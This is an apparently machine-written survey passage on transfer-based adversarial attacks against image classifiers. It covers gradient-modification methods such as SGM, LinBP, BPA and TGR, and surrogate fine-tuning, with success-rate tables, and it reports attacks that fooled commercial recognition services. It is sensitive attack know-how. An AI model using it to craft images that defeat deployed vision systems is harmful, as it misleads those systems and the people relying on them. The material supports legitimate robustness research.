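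The idea for SGM came from a test on a ResNet-18 with 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16 levels. At each of the last three blocks, Wu and colleagues sent the gradient through either the skip connection or the residual branch. Bypassing the last two residual branches raised I-FGSM's success rate against VGG-19 from 52.52% to 62.10%. Wang, Mo and colleagues warn that removing the gradient from every residual branch would leave the attack with too little information about the image, so SGM shrinks these gradients instead of deleting them.

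Wu and colleagues then attacked Inception v3 from eight surrogates with γ = 0.5. They used ten steps of PGD, which is similar to I-FGSM but allows larger steps.

| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with SGM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.23% | 28.92% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.38% | 43.43% | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.80% | 36.71% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 22.98% | 38.38% | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.56% | 44.84% | 18.3 |
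| DenseNet-121 | 30.71% | 57.38% | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.90% | 60.45% | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.01% | 65.48% | 29.5 |

They conclude that images transfer better when the surrogate has more skip connections. That holds within each family of similar networks, but the number can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-34, with 16 blocks, gains more than ResNet-101, which has 33 blocks of a different design.

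### Why the skip connections might transfer better

Wu and colleagues think skip connections expose low-level information, which different networks share more than they share high-level features. Wang, Mo and colleagues add a mathematical argument based on IAA's alignment measure, which scores how well an attack's direction leads away from the real data. Their proposition is that for some γ between 0 and 1, SGM's direction is at least as well aligned as the true gradient.

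The assumptions are very narrow. The input has only two values, there are two classes, and the network is a single residual block, x + g(x). The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero once the correct class scores at least 1. The derivatives of g must have a combined size of at most 1, and its second derivatives must satisfy an inequality.

Even where these assumptions hold, the result does not explain why SGM helps a sign-based attack. If the correct class is the first one, the two slopes of the loss are

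−(1 + γa) and −γb,

where a and b are derivatives of g and neither is larger than 1 in size. Their signs are the same for every γ between 0 and 1, so I-FGSM would make the same move with or without SGM. The assumptions rule out a branch as steep as the −1.5 in the example above, where SGM did change the move.

The proof also doesn't help in choosing γ. It shows that the true gradient's alignment is zero or negative and that SGM's alignment approaches zero as γ does. It therefore relies on values of γ so small that the residual branch contributes almost nothing, and such values work poorly in practice. The experiments are much better evidence for SGM than this proposition is.

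### SGM without skip connections

The original SGM needs skip connections, but Wang, Mo and colleagues extended it to networks whose routes have different lengths. A basic block in Inception v3 sends its input along four parallel paths, which contain one, one, two and three convolutional layers. They multiply the gradient by γ at every convolutional layer, so the block's derivative becomes

γP₁′ + γP₂′ + γ²P₃′ + γ³P₄′,

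where P₁ to P₄ are the four paths. They do not count pooling as a layer, because it is such a simple operation. Applying the decay at every convolutional layer, instead of once per path, turned out to be critical. In P-DARTS, a network that came from an automated architecture search, they apply it at every ReLU.

With an Inception v3 surrogate and γ = 0.6, SGM raised PGD's success rate from 29.74% to 45.43% against VGG-16 and from 29.63% to 44.90% against Inception v4. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, SGM treated the attention layer and the layer after it as two residual branches. The success rate against VGG-16 then rose less, from 16.34% to 21.04%.

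Even this version cannot help with a network that has only one route, such as VGG-19. The whole gradient passes through the same n layers, so SGM would multiply it by γⁿ. That changes the gradient's size but not its signs, so a sign-based attack would produce the same image.

### Linear backpropagation

LinBP works on VGG-19 because it changes the ReLUs instead. For three layers with weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, the true backward pass multiplies the gradient by

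W₃ · M₂ · W₂ · M₁ · W₁.

Each M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU and a 0 for every inactive one. LinBP drops these matrices and uses

W₃ · W₂ · W₁.

Guo and colleagues do this only from a chosen layer onwards and compute the true derivative for earlier layers.

On CIFAR-10, I-FGSM with LinBP fooled the wide ResNet 91.60% of the time, up from 64.32% with the true gradient. Attacks from the fine-tuned network without the ReLUs did about as well, at 91.36%. A single FGSM step with LinBP also fooled the VGG-19 surrogate itself 92.50% of the time, compared with 66.68% for the true gradient. As with SGM, the altered gradient worked better than the true one over a long step.

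Residual networks need an extra correction. For a block with one ReLU inside its branch, the true derivative is 1 + W₁M₁W₂, in the order that Guo and colleagues write it. Many of the ReLUs in later layers are inactive, so dropping M₁ can make the branch's gradient much larger and leave the skip connection with a smaller share of the total. SGM's results suggest that this would hurt transfer. LinBP therefore uses

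1 + α · W₁W₂, where α = ‖W₁M₁W₂‖ / ‖W₁W₂‖.

The factor α shrinks the branch's gradient back to its original size but keeps its new direction. α is computed from the gradients at each block, so the attacker doesn't have to choose it.

Suppose, for example, that a branch has one active unit, which passes back the gradient (0.6, 0), and one inactive unit, which would pass back (0, 0.8) if it were active. The true branch gradient is (0.6, 0), with length 0.6. Without the ReLUs it is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1, so α = 0.6 and the renormalised gradient is (0.36, 0.48). Its length is again 0.6, but its larger component now comes from the inactive unit.

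On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues applied LinBP to the last eight blocks of a ResNet-50 and attacked five other networks with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels. The average success rate was 38.64% for I-FGSM, 52.12% for SGM with its best γ, 67.76% for ILA and 75.53% for LinBP. All the attacks ran long enough to level off, with 300 steps for I-FGSM, SGM and LinBP.

### Smoother derivatives for ReLU and max-pooling

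LinBP passes the same gradient through an inactive unit whether its input is −0.01 or −5, although a small change to the image is more likely to activate the unit at −0.01. A smooth derivative can have different values at the two inputs. Xu and colleagues describe ConBP, a 2021 successor to LinBP, as replacing the sparse gradient of the ReLU with a smoother one.

The Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) smooths max-pooling as well. In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) hypothesize that non-linear layers hurt transfer by blocking so much of the gradient. They tested this by blocking or restoring random parts of the gradient in a ResNet-50. The averages below are for the momentum attack on nine other networks at a budget of 8/255.

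| Change to the backward pass | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7% |
| Block half of the gradient between two stages | 25.2% |
| Block nine-tenths of it | 20.1% |
| Replace half of the zeros in the ReLU derivative with ones | 32.4% |
| Replace all of them | 32.3% |
| Replace three-tenths of the zeros in the max-pooling derivative with ones | 30.8% |
| Replace all of them | 26.0% |

Restoring blocked gradient can clearly help, but the amount that gets through is not all that matters. Blocking an extra half of the gradient lowers success by only 1.5 points, and restoring the second half of the ReLU gradient adds nothing. With max-pooling, replacing every zero lowered success against all six ordinary networks and raised it only against the three adversarially trained ones. The attack seems to need a sensible way of distributing the restored gradient.

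For each ReLU, BPA uses the derivative of SiLU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU:

s(z) · (1 + z · (1 − s(z))), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The table compares the three derivatives, leaving out LinBP's renormalisation.

| Input to the unit | True ReLU | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 1 | −0.027 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | −0.091 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.091 |

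BPA passes back about half of the gradient when a ReLU's input is near zero, where the unit is easiest to switch on or off. When the input is strongly negative, BPA passes back almost none of the gradient, and the little that remains has its sign reversed.

In a max-pooling window, BPA shares the gradient among all the positions. The position with value zᵢ receives a share of

exp(t · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t · zⱼ),

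where the sum runs over the window and t controls how strongly the gradient favours the largest value. At t = 0 every position gets an equal share, and as t grows the shares approach those of ordinary max-pooling. For values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 with t = 10, the shares are about 72%, 26%, 1% and 0.5%. The runner-up gets a substantial part of the gradient, as it should when a small change to the image could make it the largest. The shares always add up to one, unlike when every zero becomes a one.

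Wang, Tong and He tested the two changes separately on the same nine networks, again with momentum. The average success rate was 26.9% with the true gradient, 34.4% with the new max-pooling derivative, 40.1% with the new ReLU derivative and 47.0% with both. A ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, so the gain from the new max-pooling derivative is large for a change to a single layer. SGM scored 34.8% and LinBP 35.8%.

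BPA's advantage was even clearer with VGG-19 as the surrogate, where momentum alone averaged 20.8%, LinBP 20.7% and BPA 37.4%. LinBP had helped a lot on the VGG-19 that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, so its benefit doesn't always carry over to a larger dataset. VGG-19's five max-pooling layers, which LinBP leaves unchanged, may account for part of the difference.

BPA also improved targeted attacks, although success rates stayed low. DenseNet assigned the target label to 4.48% of PGD examples crafted on a ResNet-50 with the true gradient, 15.08% with SGM, 16.08% with LinBP and 23.76% with BPA.

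BPA cannot be applied directly to vision transformers, because they generally lack the ReLU and max-pooling layers it changes. Wang, Tong and He suggest that altering the derivative of softmax, which transformers use to compute attention weights, might extend the idea to them. LinBP also cannot be applied directly to networks without ReLUs.

### Searching for a backward pass

SGM, LinBP and BPA require someone to choose which derivatives to change and by how much. Backpropagation Path Search (PAS), from Xu and colleagues, automates this choice for a given surrogate. It combines an SGM-style decay on residual branches, a LinBP-style derivative for ReLUs, and SkipConv, a new change to convolutional layers.

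A convolution has no skip connection, so SkipConv creates one by splitting its kernel, the grid of weights that the layer slides across its input. If the kernel is k, SkipConv writes it as I + (k − I), where I simply passes each position through and adds up the channels. Because convolution is linear, the two parts together give the original output. In the backward pass, SkipConv shrinks only the second part:

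I + γ · (k − I).

In an invented one-dimensional example with one channel, k is (0.2, 0.4, −0.6) and I is (0, 1, 0). With γ = 0.5, the backward pass uses (0.1, 0.7, −0.3). The central weight moves towards 1 and the neighbouring weights move towards 0, so more of the gradient passes straight through. At γ = 1 the kernel is unchanged.

PAS gives each changed layer its own γ and searches for a good combination as follows:

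1. Choose a set of γ values by Bayesian optimisation, as IAA does for its settings.
2. Make adversarial versions of 256 images with a single step on the altered surrogate.
3. Measure how many of them fool a second network, the validation model, which is normally VGG-19.
4. Repeat for 2,000 trials and keep the best combination for the full attack.

The search takes about 20 times as long as making 1,000 images with a ten-step attack, but the attacker runs it only once per surrogate.

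With a ResNet-152 surrogate, PAS succeeded 83.82% of the time against Inception v3, compared with 53.16% for SGM and 76.34% for IAA. Against a vision transformer, it succeeded 50.26% of the time, compared with 11.72% for SGM. Xu and colleagues copied the rival methods' results from earlier papers, so differences in implementation may explain some of the gap. PAS also used a second network during its search.

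Their ablation, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, suggests that the second network is not the main reason for the gain.

| Version of PAS | Ordinary targets | Defended targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, validated on VGG-19 | 90.43% | 66.63% | 83.94% |
| Full search, validated on the ResNet-50 itself | 87.81% | 60.52% | 80.37% |
| SkipConv only | 76.16% | 38.33% | 65.85% |
| SGM-style decay only | 57.36% | 23.80% | 48.21% |
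| Random search | 33.34% | 20.30% | 29.43% |

Validating on the surrogate itself lowers performance by only 3.6 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that scoring each trial with a one-step attack keeps the search from overfitting to the validation model. Random combinations do very badly, so having many adjustable derivatives helps only if there is a good way to set them. PAS's modules are designed for convolutional networks, and Xu and colleagues leave versions for transformers to future work.

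### Scores on the 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested SGM, LinBP and BPA with momentum on a ResNet-50. Their benchmark does not include PAS or ConBP.

| Attack | Average success | Average without the surrogate | Success against VGG-16 | Success against PiT | Success against HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 57.9% | 22.5% | 17.9% |
| SGM | 46.5% | 42.1% | 73.2% | 33.5% | 25.3% |
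| LinBP | 46.6% | 42.1% | 87.7% | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| BPA | 66.5% | 64.0% | 96.9% | 50.2% | 76.3% |

SGM and LinBP have almost the same average but different strengths. LinBP does much better than SGM against VGG-16 but barely improves on momentum against PiT, a vision transformer. BPA is well ahead of both, especially against the denoising defence HGD. None of the three improves much on momentum against the adversarially trained network, where momentum scores 40.6% and BPA 43.9%.

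SGM and LinBP tie in the benchmark, but Guo and colleagues reported a large lead for LinBP. The number of steps may explain the difference. Their tests and those of Wang, Tong and He share five target architectures and use nearly the same budget (0.03 and 8/255). Without momentum, LinBP averaged 46.2% over these five targets and SGM averaged 32.0% in Guo and colleagues' 300-step tests, a lead of 14 points. In Wang, Tong and He's tests, which used ten steps like the benchmark, the averages were 40.5% and 36.6%, a lead of 4 points. The two papers differ in other settings too, but LinBP's full advantage may appear only in long attacks.

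### Choosing γ and the layers to change

The best γ for SGM depends much more on the surrogate than on the target. Wu and colleagues found that success kept rising as they lowered γ to about 0.2 on ResNets and 0.5 on DenseNets. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that about 0.6 worked best on Inception v3.

Setting γ too high loses much of SGM's possible gain. In attacks from ResNet-152 on Inception v3, PGD alone succeeded 26.56% of the time, while PGD with SGM succeeded 44.84% of the time at γ = 0.5 and 57.22% at γ = 0.2. Wang, Mo and colleagues used 0.6 for every surrogate as a compromise, and Wang, Tong and He used 0.5 on a ResNet-50, so both sets of results probably understate how well SGM can work on ResNets.

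If γ is too low, success falls again because the attack loses the high-level information that identifies the class. On networks without skip connections, every route includes at least one decay, so the gradient may also become vanishingly small.

The success rate on the surrogate is of little use for detecting a poor choice of γ. On ResNet-152 it was 99.91% for PGD and 99.87% for SGM at γ = 0.2, even though success on other networks changed enormously. A better way to choose γ is to try several values and test the images on another public network. The value that works best there will usually work well on the real target too.

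How well LinBP and BPA work depends on which layers they change. Wang, Tong and He found that changing only the last ReLU gave BPA a large gain. Changing earlier ReLUs as well helped further against most targets but slightly reduced success against a few, such as PNASNet. They chose to start in the third of the network's four stages, as LinBP does.

BPA's pooling setting t also needs to suit the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, attack success was lowest at t = 0, which spreads the gradient evenly, and levelled off from about t = 10. Wang, Tong and He used t = 1 for VGG-19.

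The combinations that PAS found broadly agree with these choices. They often have very small γ values in the final layers, where LinBP and BPA also make their changes, and a less regular pattern in the middle layers. They never suppress the gradient in several neighbouring layers at once because, according to Xu and colleagues, doing so would lose information.

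## Changing attention and token gradients in vision transformers

Since LinBP and BPA do not carry over to most vision transformers, attacks designed for transformers change how the network handles tokens and attention weights.

### Four routes through each block

A transformer block contains two residual branches in a row. An attention layer first adds a correction a to the tokens, and a small two-layer network, the MLP, then adds a second correction m to each token separately. Leaving out the normalisation layers, Wang, Mo and colleagues expand the block's derivative as

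(1 + m′)(1 + a′) = 1 + a′ + m′ + m′a′.

In each block, the gradient can therefore go through neither layer, only the attention, only the MLP, or both. SGM shrinks the gradient on every route except the one that skips both layers, as it does in a ResNet. ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer, has 12 blocks and so 4¹² (about 17 million) routes, far more than a ResNet-50 has.

BPA's rule for ReLUs would change little in a vision transformer, because the MLP uses GELU, a smooth activation whose derivative is about 0.49 at an input of −0.01 and −0.09 at −2. BPA substitutes almost the same values for the ReLU's derivative, so a transformer already passes back the gradient that BPA restores in a ResNet.

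The attention layer is more distinctive. Its output is the attention weights A times the values V, so by the product rule a small change in the input changes the output by

A · dV + dA · V.

The first term comes from changes in the values and the second from changes in how the layer mixes them.

### Blocking the gradient through the attention weights

Pay No Attention (PNA) drops the second term by computing the attention weights as usual in the forward pass and treating them as constants in the backward pass. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) suspect that these weights are highly specific to one model.

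In a hypothetical example, a token's output mixes two values, 3 and 1, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Increasing a pixel raises the first value at a rate of 0.2 and shifts weight from the first value to the second at a rate of 0.15. The true derivative is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.15 × (3 − 1) = −0.16. PNA ignores the shift in weight and keeps only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so it would move the pixel in the opposite direction from an attack that uses the true derivative.

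Wei and colleagues tested this with I-FGSM on ViT-B/16. They split the 12 attention layers into three groups of four and tried every combination of blocked and open groups. The average attack success rate against other transformers was 29.92% with all groups open and 42.47% with all groups blocked.

They usually combine PNA with PatchOut, which perturbs a random 130 of the image's 196 patches at each step, and with an extra loss term that rewards larger perturbations. Neither addition needs access to the network's internals, so both are model-agnostic. The table shows what each part contributes, again with I-FGSM on ViT-B/16. The baseline is slightly lower than in the first test, and Wei and colleagues do not explain the difference.

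| Parts used | Other transformers | Ordinary convolutional networks | Robustly trained convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97% | 10.63% | 5.50% |
| PNA | 42.47% | 18.75% | 10.97% |
| PatchOut and the size term | 48.82% | 24.55% | 14.67% |
| All three | 59.15% | 36.23% | 23.87% |

PNA is the strongest single component, but the two model-agnostic components together outperform it. Methods that leave the surrogate unchanged therefore contribute substantially to the published scores for "PNA with PatchOut".

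### Removing extreme token gradients

Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) reduces the attention gradient instead of blocking it, and also changes the gradient elsewhere in the transformer block. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the variance of the gradient grows as the gradient travels back towards the image. In a momentum attack on ViT-B/16, the variance averaged 7.5 in the last blocks and 70.9 in the first ones. The paper attributes the extreme gradient values to features that only the surrogate relies on.

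During the backward pass, TGR does the following in every block:

1. Multiply the gradient by 0.25 at the attention weights and the MLP, and by 0.75 at the layer that computes the queries, keys and values.
2. In each channel of the last two, set the gradients of the highest and lowest tokens to zero.
3. Find the extreme entries among the attention weights as well. Each entry there belongs to a pair of tokens, so set its whole row and column to zero.

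Suppose the gradients of five tokens in one MLP channel are (0.2, −3.0, 0.1, 0.4, 2.5). TGR sets the two extreme values to zero and multiplies the rest by 0.25, which gives (0.05, 0, 0.025, 0.1, 0). TGR cut the gradient variance in the first blocks from 70.9 to 6.6, compared with 34.0 for variance tuning.

The scaling resembles SGM's decay, so it may account for part of the gain. But success also rose when Zhang and colleagues removed one extreme token at each end instead of none, and it fell when they removed more than three. Most of the benefit came from changing the attention weights, which alone raised average success against transformers from 56.2% to 67.4%. Changing only the MLP raised it to 57.3%.

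The averages below come from their tests with momentum. The first figure in each cell is for seven other transformers and the second is for four ordinary convolutional networks. PNA runs without PatchOut here.

| Surrogate | Momentum | SGM | PNA | TGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9% / 29.0% | 58.9% / 27.8% | 62.8% / 38.8% | 69.8% / 42.7% |
| PiT-B | 36.7% / 32.0% | 61.6% / 44.1% | 63.9% / 54.6% | 78.7% / 68.0% |
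| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1% / 43.7% | 81.5% / 46.4% | 79.2% / 52.1% | 84.8% / 54.0% |
| Visformer-S | 42.5% / 40.8% | 37.3% / 37.4% | 54.9% / 52.1% | 62.7% / 62.2% |

TGR is the strongest attack with every surrogate, but the choice of surrogate matters about as much as the choice of attack. Adversarial examples crafted with TGR on PiT-B fool convolutional networks far more often than those crafted with TGR on ViT-B/16. SGM weakens the attack on Visformer-S, a hybrid of convolution and attention, so skip connections alone are not enough to make SGM work.

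Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT), a later method, also changes the backward pass. It adjusts gradient scaling separately for each layer, weakens the gradient through attention, and discards patches according to their meaning in the image instead of at random. In effect, it combines and refines TGR and PatchOut.

Virtual Dense Connection (VDC) adds connections that carry gradient from deeper attention layers and MLPs back to earlier ones without changing the forward pass. This increases the influence of deep attention layers, whereas PNA and TGR reduce the influence of attention. Wang, Ge and colleagues still measured a higher score for VDC than for PNA with PatchOut, so attention gradients are probably not harmful in every form.

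### Shuffling tokens

Changes to the forward pass have to be mild in convolutional networks but can be much stronger in transformers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* that ViT's accuracy on ImageNet stayed stable when they removed up to half of its patch tokens or attention weights.

Self-Attention Patches Restructure (SAPR) uses this tolerance. Before each attention layer, it shuffles the tokens with a set probability. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Restructure Embedded Patches*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2022) combined SAPR with momentum and ran 50 steps. Average success against nine other networks rose from 20.02% to 35.53% with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and from 27.34% to 53.10% with DeiT-small.

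They credit the more varied connections between patches. This can't be the whole explanation for a plain ViT, where attention compares every pair of tokens regardless of order. A more likely explanation is that the skip connection keeps the old order, so each token receives a correction computed for another.

The best threshold ranged from 0.15 for ViT-B/16 to 0.5 for T2T-ViT-24. Zhou and colleagues chose the thresholds by measuring success on 60 target networks, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

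### Disturbing attention and remembering old tokens

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR) in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*. FPR multiplies each attention weight in a few chosen blocks by its own random number between 1 − d and 1 + d, then applies softmax again so that each row sums to one.

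They set d to 25 for ViT-B/16, so the multipliers run from −24 to 26. They argue that multipliers this large push the new weights towards 0 or 1, where the derivative of softmax is close to zero, which would make this a gentler form of PNA. But with 197 tokens, the average attention weight is about 0.005, and even the largest multiplier raises that only to 0.13. Softmax gives nearly equal weights when its inputs are all this close to zero, so in many rows the change probably flattens the attention instead.

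Their comparison also suggests that the lost gradient is not the main reason for the gain. When they restricted each method to the same five blocks, blocking the attention gradient completely gave an average success rate of 60.6%, while the random multipliers gave 80.3%. Momentum alone gave 50.9%.

FPR's second change applies momentum to the tokens. If Eₜ is the output of an attention layer or MLP at step t of the attack, FPR replaces it with

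Êₜ = η · Êₜ₋₁ + s · Eₜ,

where η is 0.3 and s is 0.8 for ViT-B/16. If the stored part counts as a constant during the current step, the gradient through each branch also shrinks by the factor s, as it would in SGM with γ = 0.8.

With ViT-B/16, the random multipliers raised average success against convolutional networks from 50.2% to 78.4%, the token momentum raised it to 79.6%, and the two together raised it to 83.8%. These gains depend on choosing the right blocks. Applying the random multipliers in all 12 blocks lowered average success to 47.0%, and choosing five blocks at random reduced the complete attack's average to 70.7%.

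Ren and colleagues also tested the attacks on two commercial image-recognition services, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun. Out of 50 images, FPR fooled Baidu Cloud on 43 and Aliyun on 40, while TGR fooled each service on 39. The sample is too small to rank the attacks, but the results show that images made using a public transformer can fool deployed systems.

### Learning which redundant parts to disturb

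LL2S, from Liu, Wang and colleagues, draws on a larger set of forward changes. Attention layers run several attention computations, called heads, side by side, and many heads look at similar regions. LL2S can do any of the following in a block:

- Set a random share of the raw attention scores to zero. Softmax still gives those pairs some weight, so this makes the scores neutral instead of removing the connection.
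- Shuffle the attention patterns among the heads while leaving each head's values in place.
- Add a few tokens from the clean image.
- Replace the MLP's output with the average over several copies that each drop different units. Dropping 30% of the units worked best, a far larger share than Ghost Networks drops in Inception v3.

LL2S keeps a table of the probability of choosing each operation in each block. At every step, it samples operations from the table and raises the probability of those that produced a high loss. The loss comes from the surrogate, so the attacker needs no second network, but the search does not measure transfer directly.

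Before attacking the surrogate, LL2S also appends extra tokens and trains them to make the surrogate resist the attack. With 10 such tokens trained separately for each image, average success rose from 54.09% to 58.45%, and with 400 it reached 68.33%. When the tokens were instead trained once and reused for every image, 10 of them lowered success to 21.88%, but 400 raised it to 69.76%. Adding 400 tokens roughly triples the number the transformer has to process.

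### Turning one transformer into an ensemble

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) proposed Self-Ensemble in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* after finding that momentum attacks from DeiT-B, with 86 million parameters, transferred less well to some targets than attacks from DeiT-T, with 5 million. They suspected that the attack made poor use of the larger network.

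A ViT makes its prediction from a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the patches. Every block updates this token, but an ordinary attack uses only the final version. Self-Ensemble passes the class token from every block to the network's final classifier and attacks all the resulting predictions together, so a 12-block transformer acts as an ensemble of 12 classifiers.

The weakness is that the classifier was trained only on the last class token. In the DeiT models, predictions from the first six blocks had almost zero accuracy. Token refinement therefore inserts a small module between each block and the classifier. The module arranges the patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, processes them with a convolution and averages them into one token. It also passes the class token through an MLP, then merges the result with the averaged patch token.

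These modules need training on ImageNet for each surrogate. Without them, Self-Ensemble only reads hidden tokens, so it is a borderline case like the feature-level losses, but the version with the modules clearly modifies the model.

### Scores on the 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested these attacks with a ViT surrogate, except for Self-Ensemble with refinement, which used its own trained surrogate. The overall average covers all thirteen targets, including ViT itself.

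| Attack | Overall average | Average without ViT | PiT, Visformer and Swin | Four convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 53.6% | 50.1% | 59.6% | 58.3% |
| Self-Ensemble with refinement | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 69.2% |
| SAPR | 56.4% | 52.8% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| VDC | 59.3% | 55.9% | 68.7% | 63.9% |
| TGR | 61.7% | 58.6% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| FPR | 62.1% | 59.0% | 64.2% | 73.1% |
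| ATT | 63.9% | 60.9% | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| LL2S | 75.6% | 73.6% | 85.8% | 84.3% |

LL2S is far ahead of the rest, though it combines the most components. FPR barely beats TGR here, whereas Ren and colleagues reported a lead of 7.4 points with ViT-B/16. Liu, Wang and colleagues found TGR ahead, by 68.4% to 65.6%. FPR's advantage may depend on its carefully chosen settings or on the targets. In the same test, the model-agnostic PGN scored 77.8%, behind only LL2S at 86.9%.

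The last two columns show similar average success rates against transformers and convolutional networks, but two easy targets, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, raise the convolutional average. TGR fools these two 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 59.7% for ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Zhang and colleagues used only large Inception and ResNet models as convolutional targets, and found them clearly harder to fool than transformers.

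Attack success also varies a lot among transformers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, TGR images made on ViT-B/16 fooled CaiT, DeiT and ConViT about 85% of the time, but PiT only 49.5%, close to the rate for Inception v3 (47.5%). A target's similarity to the surrogate seems to matter more than whether it is a transformer.

### Moving a method to another transformer

SAPR requires the least change to the model, because it only reorders the tokens entering an attention layer. Zhou and colleagues ran it on eleven surrogates, including three versions of Swin, a transformer that computes attention inside small windows. With Swin-L as the surrogate and momentum added, SAPR raised average success from 10.04% to 22.11%. The attacker still has to choose a threshold for each network.

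PNA should work wherever the attacker can find the attention weights, and both PNA and TGR ran successfully on the hybrid Visformer. Zhang and colleagues also applied TGR to the feature maps of a ResNet. This version of TGR fooled Inception v3 75.5% of the time, compared with 66.3% for variance tuning, but did worse than variance tuning against two adversarially trained networks.

Swin is harder for TGR because the rows and columns that TGR removes belong to separate windows. Liu, Wang and colleagues left TGR and FPR out of their Swin comparison because no implementations were available. Ren and colleagues tested FPR on four surrogates, none of them Swin or Visformer, and chose a different list of blocks for each.

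LL2S required new code for each design. PiT keeps its tokens in a square grid, so Liu, Wang and colleagues added the extra tokens along the right and bottom edges. Swin has a fixed input size and no class token, so they inserted the extra tokens directly into the attention layers. The average attack success rate over eight networks, including the surrogate itself, was 86.9% with ViT as the surrogate, 87.4% with PiT and 88.9% with Swin.

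Self-Ensemble depends most on the architecture, because some transformers have few class tokens or none. Naseer and colleagues suggest using the average of Swin's patch tokens in place of a class token. Wei and colleagues found that Self-Ensemble without refinement worked poorly across different designs.

Model-agnostic methods can be applied to a new architecture without rewriting, but they don't always suit it. In Wei and colleagues' tests with four transformer surrogates, TIM's gradient blurring raised I-FGSM's average success against all seven convolutional targets but lowered it against all eight transformers.

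## Fine-tuning or retraining the surrogate

Most of the attacks in the last three sections keep the surrogate's original weights, but an attacker with training data can also change them. After training, the surrogate is an ordinary network whose backward pass matches its forward pass, and any attack can run on it. The difficulty is choosing a training objective, since the attacker cannot measure success against an unknown target.

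### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training makes a network resist attack by training it on adversarial images with their correct labels. It looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r.

The training budget r limits the length of the whole perturbation δ rather than the change to each pixel. At every training step, an inner attack finds a harmful δ, and the network then learns to classify x + δ correctly.

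*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ten public ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with perturbation budgets from r = 0 (ordinary training) to r = 5. The useful budgets are much smaller than the attack's, which allows each value in an image to change by up to 16 colour levels. Spread evenly over an image's 150,000 values, r = 0.1 changes each value by about 0.07 levels and r = 3 by about 2.

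The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps on 1,000 images and combined momentum, DIM and TIM with a loss that raises the target class's raw score. The table gives the share of images that each target model assigned to the target class. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

| Target | Surrogate with r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
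| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Against convolutional networks, success peaked at about r = 0.1 and then fell substantially. The best budget was higher for transformers, so an attacker who does not know the target's architecture has to choose a compromise between the two. The best budget also depends on the attack's loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, success against VGG-16 was higher at r = 1 (69.3%) than at r = 0.1 (59.4%) or r = 0 (9.6%).

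The decline applies only to ordinary targets. When Springer and colleagues attacked networks adversarially trained with r = 3, adversarial images made on the ordinary surrogate did not transfer, but success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

### Why a little robustness helps and a lot hurts

Springer and colleagues think that slightly robust networks share more features with other networks. To test this, they altered an image until its activations in the surrogate's last hidden layer were similar to those of a second, unrelated image. They then checked whether the two images also had similar activations in the target's last hidden layer.

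Over 9,900 such pairs, the average cosine similarity between VGG-16's two responses was 0.33 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.53 at r = 0.1 and 0.33 at r = 5. For ViT, the corresponding values were 0.07, 0.21 and 0.09. The researchers suggest that a very robust surrogate ignores fragile features that ordinary networks use, so an attack on it does not alter them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same rise and fall with two quantities:

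- Smoothness describes how little the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes. They measure it by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A smaller average σ means a smoother network.
- Gradient similarity is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's gradient at the same image.

Adversarial training lowers σ. If a training image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero, and the worst increase within a distance r is about

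½ · σ · r².

For example, the loss can rise by 1 when σ = 8 and r = 0.5. Training that reduces the worst nearby loss therefore also reduces σ, and this effect grows with the square of r.

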